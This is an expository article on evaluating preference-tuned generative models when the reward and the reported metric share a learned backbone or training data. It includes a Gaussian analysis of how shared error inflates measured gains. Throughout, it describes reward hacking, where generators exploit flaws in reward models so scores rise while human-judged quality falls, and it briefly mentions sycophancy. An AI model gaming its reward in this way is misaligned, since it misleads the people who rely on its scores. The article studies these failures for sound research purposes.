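# Evaluating preference-tuned AI models when the reward and the metric share a learned model

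## Reward, metric and outcome in preference-tuned models

Preference tuning trains generative models, such as chatbots and image generators, to produce outputs that people like better. Asking people to grade every output during training would cost too much, so developers collect a limited number of human choices, train a second model to predict them, and use that model's score, called the reward, to steer the first model's training. To report how much the generator improved after tuning, developers often use another automatic score, called the metric, also to save money.

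Rewards and metrics do nearly the same job, since each gives an output a number for how good it is. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, found that they nonetheless come from separate research communities, with fewer than a tenth of citations crossing between the fields. Even so, developers often build the reward and the metric on the same pretrained network, or fit them to the same human data, so both can make the same mistakes. A generator that learns to exploit such a mistake scores better on both, while people who look at its outputs may see no improvement, or a decline.

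### Embeddings and backbones

To compare a caption with a picture, a neural network first turns each into an embedding, a vector that usually has several hundred numbers or more. Similar inputs get embeddings that lie close together. CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021, produces embeddings for both text and images. Its text encoder and image encoder learned to predict which caption went with which image in a huge, noisy collection from the internet, without using human judgments of quality.

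A pretrained network on which developers build something else is the backbone of the new model. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), which introduced a score called HPS v2, took as its backbone a large CLIP variant, ViT-H/14, that the OpenCLIP project had trained on about two billion captioned images. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, started from a CLIP of the same size to make PickScore. For a prompt x and an image a, PickScore is the inner product of the two embeddings times a learned constant T:

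$$s(x,a) = T \cdot E_{\text{text}}(x) \cdot E_{\text{image}}(a)$$

The fine-tuning took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

The LAION aesthetic score is simpler and does not use the prompt. According to *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025), a smaller CLIP (ViT-L/14) embeds the image, and a small network converts the embedding into one number, typically between 1 and 10. Some scores use other backbones. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues chose BLIP, a vision-language network, because it did better than CLIP in their first trials.

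The choice of backbone matters because a score computed only from embeddings cannot reflect details the embeddings leave out. If a normal hand and a six-fingered hand have almost the same embedding, they will get almost the same score, however carefully the developers collected the human data.

### From pairwise choices to a score

That human data usually consists of choices between two outputs. Kirstain and colleagues built a web app in which a user writes a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image, and the user chooses again. The version of their dataset used for PickScore has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users.

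To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every output a strength and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap. For outputs a and b to the same prompt x, with σ the logistic function,

$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,a)-R(x,b)\big) = \frac{e^{R(x,a)}}{e^{R(x,a)}+e^{R(x,b)}}$$

A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of one point means a 73% chance for the higher-scoring output, and a gap of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

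$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,a_{\text{chosen}})-R(x,a_{\text{rejected}})\big)\big]$$

*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives this as the standard loss for image reward models, and ImageReward uses it too. Kirstain and colleagues wrote their loss as a divergence between the user's choice and the predicted probabilities. The two losses are identical when the user picks a winner, and a tie counts as half a win for each image.

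The formula constrains only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes no prediction, so a PickScore of 22 means little unless it is compared with another score on the same prompts, such as 21. The fit also covers only the kinds of image that users saw, which in Pick-a-Pic came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL. The network's score for an image unlike any of these is an extrapolation, and a generator optimized to score highly can drift toward producing such images.

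### Two ways of raising a reward

Developers can apply that pressure by training the generator itself. The usual objective rewards high scores and charges a penalty for leaving the base model, the generator as it was before tuning. With π for the tuned model's distribution over outputs and π₀ for the base model's, it reads

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,a)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

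The KL divergence measures how far the tuned distribution has moved, and β sets the price of moving. The ideal solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{R(x,a)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If one output scores two points above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 0.5. Points that come from an error in R raise an output's probability as much as points earned through quality.

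In practice, training approaches this solution by trial and error. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the generator produce a group of images for each prompt, then makes images that beat the group's average reward more likely and the others less likely.

Best-of-n selection draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the generator. Kirstain and colleagues tried this with n = 100 and PickScore as the reward, varying the random noise and adding phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompts. Human annotators preferred the selected image to a single ordinary image in 71.4% of comparisons.

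Selection usually shifts outputs less from the base model than training does. If no outputs tie, selecting the best of n outputs gives a KL divergence from the base model of log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 3.2 for n = 64 and only 5.5 for n = 640. The penalty on divergence matters in training because training has no such built-in limit.

### One generator, three measurements

The reward, R, is the learned score that tuning or selection raises. The metric, M, is the automatic score that developers report afterwards. The outcome, Y, is what they wanted to improve, such as output quality as people judge it.

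Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, with PickScore as R. On test prompts, the average PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31 with the penalty and to 23.41 without it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if two images differ by 1.59 points, the average gain with the penalty, users should choose the higher-scoring one about 83% of the time.

On a separate set of prompts, Liu and colleagues found that the aesthetic score rose from 5.39 to 5.92 with the penalty and to 6.15 without it. The aesthetic score runs on a CLIP backbone, as PickScore does, so as M it may be less independent than it looks, even though it has its own training data and ignores the prompt. Dropping the penalty did no visible damage to image quality on their metrics, but Liu and colleagues thought this was probably because PickScore overlaps with those metrics. The scores also did not reflect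 a collapse in variety, with different random seeds producing nearly identical pictures.

Measuring Y requires showing the images to people. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied Flow-GRPO to the closely related Stable Diffusion 3 and asked 12 expert evaluators to compare images in pairs. PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82, but the evaluators judged image quality (fidelity, coherent structure and freedom from artifacts) to be lower than the base model's.

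The two studies do not match exactly, because their base models differ and the run that reached 22.82 seems to have had no penalty. Mao and colleagues list a penalized run separately, at 21.84. The aesthetic score may still have measured looks accurately. When Mao and colleagues tuned on PickScore with their own variant of the method, evaluators preferred the tuned images' aesthetics to the base model's 72.6% of the time. Image quality still tended to suffer, so a metric can measure one part of Y accurately while missing another.

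Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as optimizing an imperfect proxy until performance on the true objective gets worse. It still happens with better models; *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage generators to add garbled text that nobody requested.

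In the extreme case, the metric M and the reward R are the same score. *A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used the aesthetic score, HPS v2 and PickScore for both training and evaluation. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) object that work in this field typically reports progress on metrics from the same family as the reward, which mainly measure how well the generator fits its training signal. Such scores are still commonly used as metrics. For example, *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (November 2026) reports PickScore, ImageReward, HPS v2 and the aesthetic score.

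### Tuning as a treatment

Medical trials have long used surrogate endpoints, which are measured in place of the outcome that matters to patients, usually because that outcome is rare or slow to arrive. A trial of a heart drug, for example, might record cholesterol instead of deaths from heart disease. This substitution is justified only if the drug's effect on cholesterol predicts its effect on deaths. That is a much stronger condition than a correlation between cholesterol and deaths, which people often mistake for sufficient justification. Statisticians have developed formal tests for this condition. The best known is Prentice's criterion, which requires that the treatment give no further information about the outcome once the surrogate is known.

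The same structure fits preference tuning:

| Clinical trial | Preference tuning |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Tuning, or best-of-n selection, on R |
| Untreated control group | Base model on the same prompts |
| Surrogate endpoint (cholesterol) | Metric M |
| Outcome (death from heart disease) | Human-judged quality Y |

An ordinary trial has no exact counterpart to the reward. The closest case would be a company that screens thousands of compounds with one laboratory assay, then measures the results of its trial with a second assay that uses the same reagent. A compound that interferes with the reagent would do well in both the screening and the trial, even if it didn't help patients.

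Human-judged quality is a stand-in for what users need in the long run. Kirstain and colleagues had outside annotators guess which image the original user had picked. The annotators scored 68.0, compared with 56.8 for random guessing and 70.5 for PickScore. They did not know what the user intended by the prompt, so their votes would have been an imperfect measure of that user's satisfaction. Users' own votes can be imperfect too. Ban and colleagues tested eleven commercial generators on how many of a prompt's detailed requirements each image met. Recraft V4 came fourth of the eleven but ranked 29th on a public leaderboard of user votes, and they concluded that people sometimes put looks ahead of accuracy. For language models, Gehrmann points to evidence that reinforcement learning can produce errors that raters find increasingly hard to detect, and to sycophancy, the tendency to match a user's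 beliefs at the expense of the truth. Longer-run benefits are even harder to measure, so in practice Y serves as the outcome.

### What a rise in the metric shows

ΔM is the tuned model's average score on the metric M minus the base model's on the same prompts, and ΔY is the same difference in human-judged quality. If the reward R and M are related, and so may share errors, what can we infer about ΔY from ΔM?

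A metric's agreement with human preferences before tuning does not show that it will still agree with them after models are trained against it. Kirstain and colleagues compared PickScore's ranking of 45 generator configurations with a ranking based on real users' choices and found a correlation of 0.790, higher than for any other score they tested. But PickScore was new, and none of the generators had been trained against it. Gehrmann cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to argue that reward models and metrics should share methods but not replace each other.

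Related scores can still track real gains, though not always in proportion. In an appendix, *ImageReward* (2023) applied best-of-64 selection to images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose average ImageReward score on real users' prompts was 0.11. When PickScore selected the images, the average rose to 0.70, and people preferred the selected images to the baseline 72.2% of the time. When ImageReward selected them, and so served as both R and M, the average rose to 1.34. That gain on the metric was about twice as large, but people preferred the selected images only slightly more often, 73.3% of the time.

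## How a reward and a metric come to share a learned model

The overlap is complete when researchers use the same score to select the outputs and to measure the gain, as in the best-of-64 test of ImageReward. More often the overlap is partial, and scores that have more in common are likely to share more mistakes.

### One scorer used twice

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) introduced HPSv3, a successor to HPS v2, and used it to refine images in rounds. For each prompt, HPSv3 first picks the best of four generators. That generator makes a batch of images, and the one HPSv3 picks as best becomes the starting point for the next batch. Ma and colleagues decided how many rounds to run by looking at the HPSv3 score, which rose from 11.59 after the first round to 12.84 after the fourth. In a human comparison on 100 pairs of images, the version guided by HPSv3 beat a version guided by ImageReward 87%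 of the time. But that test compares two ways of selecting images, so it does not measure how much of the rise in HPSv3 score people would notice.

A similar overlap between reward and metric occurs in audio. CLAP is a network that embeds sounds and their descriptions in the same space, much as CLIP does for images. In *TangoFlux*, Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024) used CLAP to tune a text-to-audio generator. In each of five rounds, the generator made five clips for each of 20,000 prompts. The clip whose CLAP embedding best matched the prompt became the winner, the worst match became the loser, and the generator was trained to favor winners over losers. Hung and colleagues also used a CLAP score as one of their metrics, which rose from 0.431 to 0.480.

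The evaluation used a different CLAP checkpoint (a saved version of the network) from the one used for the reward. But the two file names differ only by the word "fusion", and both files come from the same project, so the second checkpoint is a weak check on the first. Two metrics that use other networks and compare the clips with real recordings provide better evidence. Both also improved, one from 80.2 to 75.1 and the other from 1.22 to 1.15 (lower is better), so at least part of the gain is probably real. Human listeners rated the tuned model above three rival systems but did not rate the untuned version, so their scores cannot separate the effect of tuning from that of the rest of the design.

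The overlap matters more when Hung and colleagues compare sources of training data. One round of tuning on CLAP-ranked pairs gave a CLAP score of 0.453, compared with 0.437 for BATON, a human-labeled dataset. CLAP-ranked data has an advantage on a CLAP metric almost by construction. The CLAP-ranked pairs also gave better results on the two other metrics, but only slightly.

Speech synthesis can have the same problem. Developers often measure intelligibility by running a speech recognizer on the output and counting the words it gets wrong, and they measure voice cloning by comparing embeddings of the original and cloned voices. If the recognizer also supplies the reward, a generator could learn pronunciations that sound odd to listeners even though the recognizer transcribes them perfectly.

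### Different scorers on one backbone

CLIPScore, the oldest of the common image scorers, measures the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the image. Most later scorers are pretrained networks trained further on human preference data, and several started from the same network.

| Scorer | Backbone | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP, unchanged | None |
| LAION aesthetic score | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Ratings of single images |
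| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | Pick-a-Pic: 584,000 choices by users of a web app |
| HPS v2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | HPD v2: 645,000 training choices by hired annotators |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 comparisons by hired annotators |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.52 million pairs, partly from Pick-a-Pic, HPD v2 and ImageReward |

PickScore and HPS v2 are especially close. Both training runs lasted 4,000 steps, with batches of 128 and a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is low enough to change a pretrained network only gradually. *Human Preference Score v2* updated only the last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder, so the earlier layers are unchanged from OpenCLIP.

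One known weakness of CLIP is that it tends to treat a caption as a bag of words, registering which things the caption mentions but not how they relate. In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues argue that scorers fine-tuned from CLIP therefore struggle with complex prompts. Suppose a prompt asks for a dog chasing a cat and the generator draws a cat chasing a dog. PickScore may miss the mistake, and HPS v2 may miss it for the same reason. (Zhou and colleagues include ImageReward among the CLIP-based scorers, but its backbone is BLIP.)

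Two scorers with the same backbone can still perform differently. On the Pick-a-Pic test set, PickScore predicts 70.5% of users' choices and HPS v2 predicts 63.8%, according to figures that Ma and colleagues collected. The two scorers differ mainly in the human data used to train them.

### Different backbones, the same human choices

HPSv3 has a different kind of backbone from the older scorers, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input), but 47% of its training pairs come from datasets used to train them. Of its 1.52 million pairs, 250,000 came from HPD v2, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageReward, which is most of the ImageReward dataset. If the people who labeled those pairs had a bias, such as preferring saturated colors, HPSv3 could learn the same bias as the older scorers.

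An experiment in the supplement to *HPSv3* suggests how much the training data matter. Ma and colleagues trained their new architecture on Pick-a-Pic alone and tested it on three other datasets. Its accuracy was 61.0%, 80.2% and 64.9%, compared with 61.6%, 79.8% and 65.6% for PickScore, which uses a very different network. The newer backbone therefore added little when the human choices stayed the same, although similar accuracy does not prove that the two models made the same mistakes. The backbone mattered more with the full training mixture. On images from recent generators, the new one reached 76.9% and CLIP only 63.5%.

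Other developers have since reused HPSv3's data. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on about 800,000 pairs from the HPSv3 project, with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as its backbone. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) copied the whole HPSv3 training mixture and used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as the backbone. They then tuned that generator twice with matched settings, once with their own scorer as the reward and once with HPSv3.

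Both runs went wrong around step 1,020. Faces and objects turned frontal and rigid, and invented details piled up. HPSv3 also pushed the images toward high contrast and saturation, while DiT-Reward sometimes produced muted colors and stray faces. The common failures could come from errors that both rewards learned from the same data, but the runs also shared a generator and a training algorithm, either of which could be responsible. The differences between the runs are easier to interpret because only the reward model changed. Yang and colleagues attribute them to the backbones and how they were pretrained.

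GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash, which are more distant from both rewards, graded the results. In the DiT-Reward run, their scores peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. HPSv3 might have shown the same decline, but it would have been a riskier metric because it was trained on the same pairs.

Preference datasets can overlap even when they share no votes. HPD v2 and ImageReward both took prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of users' prompts for Stable Diffusion. About 15% of DiffusionDB's prompts name the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contain "artstation", the name of an art website. The HPD v2 team used ChatGPT to remove much of this style vocabulary, but both datasets still reflect the kinds of images the same community liked to generate. *Human Preference Score v2* acknowledges that logos and graphic design are largely missing.

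### When one model teaches the other

Human choices are expensive, so developers sometimes have a strong model grade the training examples and then train a cheaper model to imitate the grades. Zhou and colleagues describe one such model, T2I-Eval, which was trained on GPT-4o's evaluations of images. Suppose a developer tunes an image generator with T2I-Eval as the reward and then has GPT-4o grade the result. If GPT-4o overrates some kind of image, T2I-Eval has probably learned to overrate it too, so the generator will make more such images and GPT-4o will grade them too highly.

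CLIP can also supply the labels used to train a reward model. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on computed labels. For ordinary images, the label was CLIP's similarity between image and prompt, divided by a threshold and capped at 1. The scorer is also a fine-tuned CLIP, so CLIPScore would be a poor independent check on a generator tuned with it. For language models, researchers use the term "preference leakage" for the bias that arises when the judge is related to the model that produced the training data.

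Outsiders cannot always tell which models are related. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both got about 22% of the questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

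### Separately built models that make the same mistakes

Even models with no such connection choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. On average, pairs of models in that test agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. In a second test, with 349 models and harder questions, pairs agreed on 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

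Kim and colleagues also found that, in the larger test, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to two models' agreement, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. In the smaller test, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more than an average pair, while a common company added only 2.2. Part of the accuracy effect may arise because accurate models mostly miss hard questions, where one wrong answer may be especially plausible, or questions whose official answer is wrong. Still, a developer who picks the best model from each of two companies should not assume that the two will make different mistakes.

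When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others, a wrong answer counted as right whenever the model acting as judge had made the same mistake. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company or family. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models by marking correct answers wrong.

Image scorers can share a mistake because their backbones learned in similar ways. CLIP and BLIP are different networks, but both learned partly by matching images to captions. Ba and colleagues argue that this leads them to penalize detail that the prompt does not mention. Their rough model of the CLIP score for an image v and a text t is

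$$\text{score}(v,t)\;\approx\;\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big[I(v;t)+I(v\mid t)\big]}}$$

Here I(t) is the information in the text, I(v;t) is the information the image and text share, and I(v|t) is the remaining information in the image. Suppose the text contains 4 units of information and the image captures all of them. If the image has 5 units of extra detail, the score is 4/√(4 × 9), or 0.67. With 12 extra units, the score falls to 0.50, although the image matches the text just as well.

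To test the idea, Ba and colleagues had a language model enrich 360,000 prompts and generated a more detailed image from each. They then checked how often existing scorers ranked the detailed image above one that a user had preferred for the original prompt. CLIP did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 58.0% for ImageReward, 71.6% for HPS v2 and 75.4% for PickScore. Training on human preference data seems to reduce the problem without removing it. However, Ba and colleagues labelled the detailed image as better by design, so these figures do not directly measure disagreement with people.

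The LAION aesthetic score did best of the existing scorers, at 77.8%, even though it runs on CLIP. It ignores the prompt, so it can't penalize detail for being unrequested. A scorer's performance therefore depends on how it uses its backbone as well as which backbone it has. However, Ma and colleagues found that the aesthetic score is strongly biased toward oil paintings.

Correlations between errors can also mislead. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not) and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. But the calculation subtracts the same outcome from both forecasts, which creates a correlation by itself. Suppose that 40% of events happen and that two forecasters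 guess independently of each other and of the facts, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The outcomes have a variance of 0.24 and the forecasts 0.0625, so the errors correlate at

$$\frac{0.24}{0.24+0.0625}\approx 0.79$$

These forecasters have only the questions in common. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared error.

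### Measuring the overlap

Simply correlating the reward with the metric does not measure their overlap either. Two scores can agree because both are right. To separate shared accuracy from shared error, one needs human ratings Y for a sample of outputs. The first step is to fit a straight line that predicts each score from the human rating:

$$R = a_R + b_R Y + e_R, \qquad M = a_M + b_M Y + e_M$$

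The residuals e are the parts of the scores that the human ratings do not explain. Since fitted residuals are uncorrelated with Y, the covariance of the two scores splits into two terms:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(R,M) = b_R\, b_M \operatorname{Var}(Y) + \operatorname{Cov}(e_R, e_M)$$

The first term is shared accuracy and the second is shared error. The table below shows invented scores that a reward and two candidate metrics, A and B, give to eight outputs. To keep the arithmetic simple, each fitted line has a slope of one and passes through the origin, so each residual is the score minus the human rating.

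| Output | Human Y | Reward R | Metric A | Metric B | Residual of R | Residual of A | Residual of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 45 | 50 | 40 | +10 | +15 | +5 |
| 2 | 35 | 25 | 20 | 30 | −10 | −15 | −5 |
| 3 | 45 | 35 | 30 | 50 | −10 | −15 | +5 |
| 4 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 40 | +10 | +15 | −5 |
| 5 | 55 | 65 | 70 | 50 | +10 | +15 | −5 |
| 6 | 55 | 45 | 40 | 60 | −10 | −15 | +5 |
| 7 | 65 | 55 | 80 | 60 | −10 | +15 | −5 |
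| 8 | 65 | 75 | 50 | 70 | +10 | −15 | +5 |

The reward correlates at 0.71 with metric A and 0.68 with metric B, so the metrics look about equally close to it. The residuals tell them apart. For R and A, the products of the residuals add up to 600, and the squares add up to 800 and 1,800, which gives

$$\frac{600}{\sqrt{800 \times 1800}} = 0.5$$

For R and B, the products cancel, so the correlation is zero. B agrees with the reward only because both track human ratings. A also tends to overrate the same outputs as the reward.

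Kim and colleagues applied a version of this to 20 language models that rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. The researchers rated the fit by hand and used their ratings as the reference. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the residuals correlated at about 0.65. The researchers subtracted the human rating directly instead of fitting a line, so this figure may be too high for the same reason as Spiro's.

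Fitting a line removes that problem, but human ratings are noisy, and any real quality that the raters miss ends up in both residuals, where it looks like shared error. Averaging over more raters helps. So does splitting the raters into two groups and using one group's ratings for the reward's residuals and the other's for the metric's. The HPD v2 test set would allow such a split, because ten people ranked each group of images.

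Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt, so evaluators should first subtract each prompt's average score from its scores and its average human rating from its ratings. The sample should also include images from the tuned model, because two scores with independent errors on the base model's images may both be too high on the tuned model's.

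## How shared error inflates the measured gain

The correlation between residuals measures how much a reward and a metric share the same errors on a fixed set of outputs. The distortion in a reported gain also depends on how tuning or selection changes those errors. A simple statistical model gives the exact size of this distortion, and relaxing the model's assumptions shows when the metric can rise while quality falls.

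### A Gaussian model of selection

Suppose that the reward and the metric each equal quality plus an error:

$$R = Y + a, \qquad M = Y + b$$

Quality and the two errors are jointly Gaussian, with standard deviations σ_Y, σ_a and σ_b. Both errors have mean zero and are independent of quality, but they are correlated with each other, with correlation ρ.

In such a distribution, the average of one quantity changes in a straight line with another. If the selected outputs average ΔR above the rest on the reward, then quality and the metric rise by

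$$\Delta Y = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,R)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}\,\Delta R, \qquad \Delta M = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(M,R)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}\,\Delta R$$

So selection on R moves each quantity in proportion to its covariance with R. For quality, that covariance is σ_Y². For the metric it is σ_Y² + ρσ_aσ_b, because b tends to be high when a is high. Dividing one gain by the other gives

$$\frac{\Delta M}{\Delta Y} = 1 + \frac{\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}{\sigma_Y^2}$$

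The inflation grows with the size of the errors and with their correlation. It shrinks when the outputs differ more in real quality.

Take best-of-16 selection with all three variances equal to 1. The highest of 16 draws from a standard Gaussian averages 1.77. The reward has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so it rises by 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50, half from quality and half from error.

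| Score | Covariance with R | Correlation with Y before selection | Rise under best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality Y | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Unrelated metric (ρ = 0) | 1.0 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| Related metric (ρ = 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.71 | 1.87 |
| Closely related metric (ρ = 0.8) | 1.8 | 0.71 | 2.25 |
| The reward used as the metric (ρ = 1) | 2.0 | 0.71 | 2.50 |

A developer who uses the metric with ρ = 0.8 will overstate the improvement by 80%. That percentage is the same for any n, but the absolute gap widens as n grows. Under best-of-100, quality rises by 1.77 and the metric by 3.19.

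In the table, the measured gain is twice as large when the metric is the reward itself as when the metric's errors are unrelated to the reward's. This matches the best-of-64 test of ImageReward, where the ImageReward score rose about twice as much when ImageReward made the selection as when PickScore did. Other combinations of error sizes would also produce this ratio, so the match doesn't show that PickScore and ImageReward have unrelated errors.

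Real scores have their own scales. With the straight-line fits used earlier to separate shared accuracy from shared error, the inflation becomes

$$1 + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(e_R,e_M)}{b_R\,b_M\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

which is 1 plus the ratio of shared error to shared accuracy. In the invented example with eight outputs, the variance of the human ratings is 125, and the residuals of the reward and metric A have a covariance of 75. After light tuning, metric A would therefore overstate the gain by 60%, and metric B would not overstate it at all.

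Training with a KL penalty gives the same ratio because, for jointly Gaussian variables, the optimal solution shifts each variable's mean by that variable's covariance with R, divided by β. With β = 1, ρ = 0.8 and unit variances, quality rises by 1.0, the metric by 1.8 and the reward by 2.0.

The result doesn't depend on bell curves if the tuning is light. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, proved that for a small KL divergence d from the base model,

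$$\Delta Y \approx A\sqrt{d} + B\,d, \qquad A = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\operatorname{Cov}(Y,R)}{\sigma_R}$$

The same theorem applies to M, so the ratio of the first-order gains again equals the ratio of the two covariances. B is zero in the Gaussian model. In general it depends on the quality of outputs with extreme rewards, and a negative B means the gain starts to level off. Actual training can be less efficient than the formula assumes. When Choi and colleagues tuned a language model, with another reward model in place of human raters, the gain was about half what the ideal solution would have achieved at the same divergence.

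### Why ordinary validation misses the problem

Before adopting a metric, developers usually check it against human ratings. In the Gaussian model, the correlation they would find is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(M,Y) = \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sqrt{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_b^2}}$$

With unit variances this is 0.71, and the formula does not include ρ. The value of ρ also does not affect how often the metric picks the better of two random outputs, which is 75% for every metric in the table. A validation study on unoptimized outputs therefore cannot distinguish a metric that will measure the gain correctly from one that will show twice the true gain, and a larger study would only estimate the 0.71 more precisely.

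We cannot determine how much error the metric and the reward share from their correlation either, as metrics A and B showed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that, for any number of automatic judges, the scores alone are not enough to determine this, because we can add any quantity to the outputs' true quality and subtract it from every judge's error without changing any score.

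Averaging several metrics may give false reassurance. Suppose four metrics have errors that correlate at 0.8 with the reward's error and with one another. Their average agrees slightly better with human ratings than a single metric does, at 0.74 instead of 0.71, because some of the individual error cancels. But the average still rises by 2.25 under best-of-16, because the error they share with the reward does not cancel. Afrin and Shihab tested real reward models and found that averaging four of them reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would. They measured error against another learned model, whose mistakes would look like error shared by all four, so the true number of equivalent independent models could be higher.

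Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating a judge against correct answers separately for each model it grades. The Gaussian model supports that advice, because an error rate measured on one model's outputs may not hold for a model tuned on a related reward.

### Older versions of the same problem

Psychologists have long studied two similar problems. Common method variance is variation in scores that comes from how researchers measure a trait rather than from the trait itself. If employees rate both their job satisfaction and their performance on one questionnaire, a good mood can raise both ratings and make the two seem connected. Criterion contamination occurs when something irrelevant influences the criterion, which is the measure of success that researchers use to judge a predictor. A supervisor who has seen job applicants' test scores may later give the high scorers better reviews, which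 makes the test look more valid than it is. Economists describe a similar effect, the winner's curse, in which the bidder who wins an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the output with the highest reward has usually benefited from a favorable error, and a metric that shares a learned model with the reward repeats part of that error.

The effect is easiest to see when all the outputs are equally good. Choosing among 16 such outputs by reward cannot change quality, but a metric with ρ = 0.8 and unit error variance still rises by 0.8 × 1.77 = 1.41. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) describes the same situation in online business experiments. Its simulation set every true effect to zero, adopted changes that looked significant on a proxy metric, and measured their benefit on the company's main metric with the same customers. Across 69 candidate proxies,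 the median apparent benefit was 0.83 standard errors, but it was almost exactly zero when measured with different customers.

Testing on new customers solves that problem because the error depends on who happened to be in the sample. But new prompts don't solve it for learned scorers, because a scorer that overrates saturated colors will probably do so on new prompts too.

Such a bias matters more if developers also use the metric to choose between successive versions of a model. The metric then becomes a second reward, even if no training algorithm uses it. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation* (Ting and Hung, 2025) models a long series of such choices. The final shortfall grew with the square of the distance between the metric's optimum and the true optimum, but only linearly with the noise in each comparison. Doubling the bias would therefore quadruple its part of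 the shortfall.

### Errors that depend on quality

In the Gaussian model with independent errors, the metric can exaggerate a gain, but quality always rises when the reward does. Quality can fall as the reward rises only if one of the model's assumptions is violated, and some violations are harmless. For example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward still ranks outputs correctly if it is too high by the same amount for every output.

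An error that varies with quality can do more damage. Choi and colleagues note that the covariance between quality and the reward then becomes σ_Y² + Cov(Y, a). If the reward tends to overrate weak outputs, Cov(Y, a) is negative and the true gain shrinks. The gain reaches zero when Cov(Y, a) equals −σ_Y², and below that value, quality falls. Even then, the metric can rise if the shared error is large enough. But checking the reward against human ratings would reveal this case, because the reward would have zero or negative correlation with quality.

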